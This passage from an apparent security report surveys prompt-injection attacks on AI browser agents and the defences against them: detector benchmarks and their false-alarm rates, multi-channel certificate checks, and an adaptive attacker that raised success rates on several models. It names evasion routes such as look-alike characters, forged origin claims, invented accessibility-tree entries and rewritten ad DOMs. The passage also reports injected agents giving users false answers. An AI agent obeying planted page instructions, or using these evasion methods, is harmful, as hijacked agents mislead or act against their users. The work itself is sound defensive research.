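Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, built a benchmark of planted instructions in realistic HTML and trained a detector on such pages. Several of them work at Perplexity, the maker of Comet. Press coverage, including The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, gave the detector a detection rate of 91%. According to the benchmark's own description, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe-Bench*, it found 84.1% of attacks (recall), and 97.8% of its alarms were correct (precision). The 91% is close to the F1 score, which combines the two:

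F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.978 × 0.841 ÷ 1.819 = 0.904

The successor, BrowseSafe++, has 38,675 pairs of pages. In each pair, one page has a planted instruction and the other doesn't. Most of the instructions come from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read. Chen and colleagues rendered every page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a full-page screenshot, and required the instruction to appear in all four. If it was missing from any of them, they moved it elsewhere on the page, and after three failures they dropped the pair. The benchmark therefore contains hardly any hidden text in this report's sense, and its scores measure how well detectors recognise instructions that each kind of agent can read.

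| Detector | Format | F1 | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98.3% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 93.0% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 91.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accessibility tree | 91.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 86.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | 78.7% | 28.1% |

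Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small models, one for text and one for screenshots, on pages from the same collection. This gives it an advantage over models that received only a prompt. A language model also rewrote each page to protect privacy but left the planted instruction unchanged, so BrowseSafe-Guard may also have been helped by learning to spot passages that don't match their surroundings.

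In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, and it separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones almost perfectly. They then tested it on banners with the same shape and font but meaningless letters. On 20 test cases, they could not show that it told these from the malicious ones better than chance, so it may mostly have detected that a banner was there.

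Even the best false-alarm rate in the table is high for ordinary browsing. On a million pages like those that Khodayari and colleagues searched, BrowseSafe-Guard would flag about 13,500 clean pages along with the eight or so that contain planted instructions. A larger share of alarms is real where attackers steer agents to their pages, but many alarms in production data are also doubtful. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious patterns had flagged. Three models voted on each page twice, and only 5.3% of the pages got the four out of six votes needed to count as an attack.

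Comparing formats helps here too. The small model GPT-OSS 20B detected 73.7% of the attacks with the best single text format, and 87.7% when a page counted as attacked if any of the three text formats triggered an alarm. The same rule would also flag a clean page if any one format triggered a false alarm.

### Evidence from three channels

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, use the comparison to check the agent's actions. If the agent proposes to click "Add to basket", their program lists the facts that must hold: a button with this label exists at that point, it fits the user's task, and the request comes from a trusted source. Separate programs check these facts against the DOM, the on-screen text read by OCR and the accessibility tree, and issue a certificate for each fact they confirm. A fixed rule allows the click only if every fact has a certificate. The model's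 description of the page doesn't count as evidence.

For facts about the source, at least one channel has to confirm that it is trusted, and none may report that it isn't. If the channels make mistakes independently, an attack has to fool them all at once:

chance of fooling all three ≤ e(DOM) × e(OCR) × e(tree)

The channels are not independent, because whoever writes a web page's DOM determines both the pixels and the accessibility tree. If three channels were independent and each failed one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. When the researchers attacked the accessibility tree and OCR together, using versions without the later fixes, all 100 attempts succeeded.

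Before the fixes, 15% of 1,500 attacks got an action approved, compared with none of 1,700 afterwards. Hidden elements, overlays, misleading aria-labels, tiny type and nearly transparent text never obtained a false certificate, even before the fixes. The attacks that worked used look-alike characters, false statements of origin in the page's code and invented entries in the accessibility tree. After the fixes, four of the five attacks on the accessibility tree still passed the tree check every time, but none got an action approved by the whole system.

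A separate test of the comparison included attacks that contain no instruction and instead make the agent believe something false about the page. Of these attacks, 40% succeeded when the system used only one channel, and none succeeded when it used all three. In a trial with a real browser, the system allowed none of 85 unsafe actions. It allowed 30 of 35 legitimate actions and asked the user about the other five. Extracting the evidence took less than 200 milliseconds per task in the larger test. The researchers wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, so attackers who study the system may still get past it.

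*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that click on coordinates. A second model receives the DOM and the proposed click, and looks for signs that the target isn't what it seems, such as a transparent overlay or a frame marked as an advert. An advertiser who controls the code of an animated banner can rewrite that part of the DOM to get past the check.

Anthropic writes that the classifiers it uses with Claude for Chrome look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements.

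### Instructions in plain view

A filter for hidden text does not stop instructions placed in visible text. Chaikin and Sahib found that the Fellou browser resisted hidden instructions to some degree but treated visible page text as trusted. Just asking the assistant to go to a website made Fellou send the page's content to its model along with the request, and instructions on the page could replace what the user wanted. They reported the problem on 20 August 2025 and published it on 21 October, without a success rate.

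On the lamp page, this would be a sentence in the product description, in normal-sized black type. It passes all six steps because it is in both the code and the picture, so withholding or labelling hidden text does not affect it. A filter still forces the attacker to write where shoppers and moderators can read the text, and many of them would report a blunt order to an AI system. Wording that fits the page is harder to notice, as in the pop-ups that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used.

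Chen and colleagues measured how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker can revise them. They started with instructions that were legible in all four formats and gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, the attacker read the agent's response and revised the wording, formatting or placement. The original instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. After revision, the rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for five other models.

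Against Sonnet 5, the revised text succeeded on 8% of tasks when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, and on 41% when the attacker only wanted the agent to give the user a different answer. A guard that checks actions, like Lan and Kaul's, can stop the first kind of harm but not the second, because a false answer involves no forbidden request.
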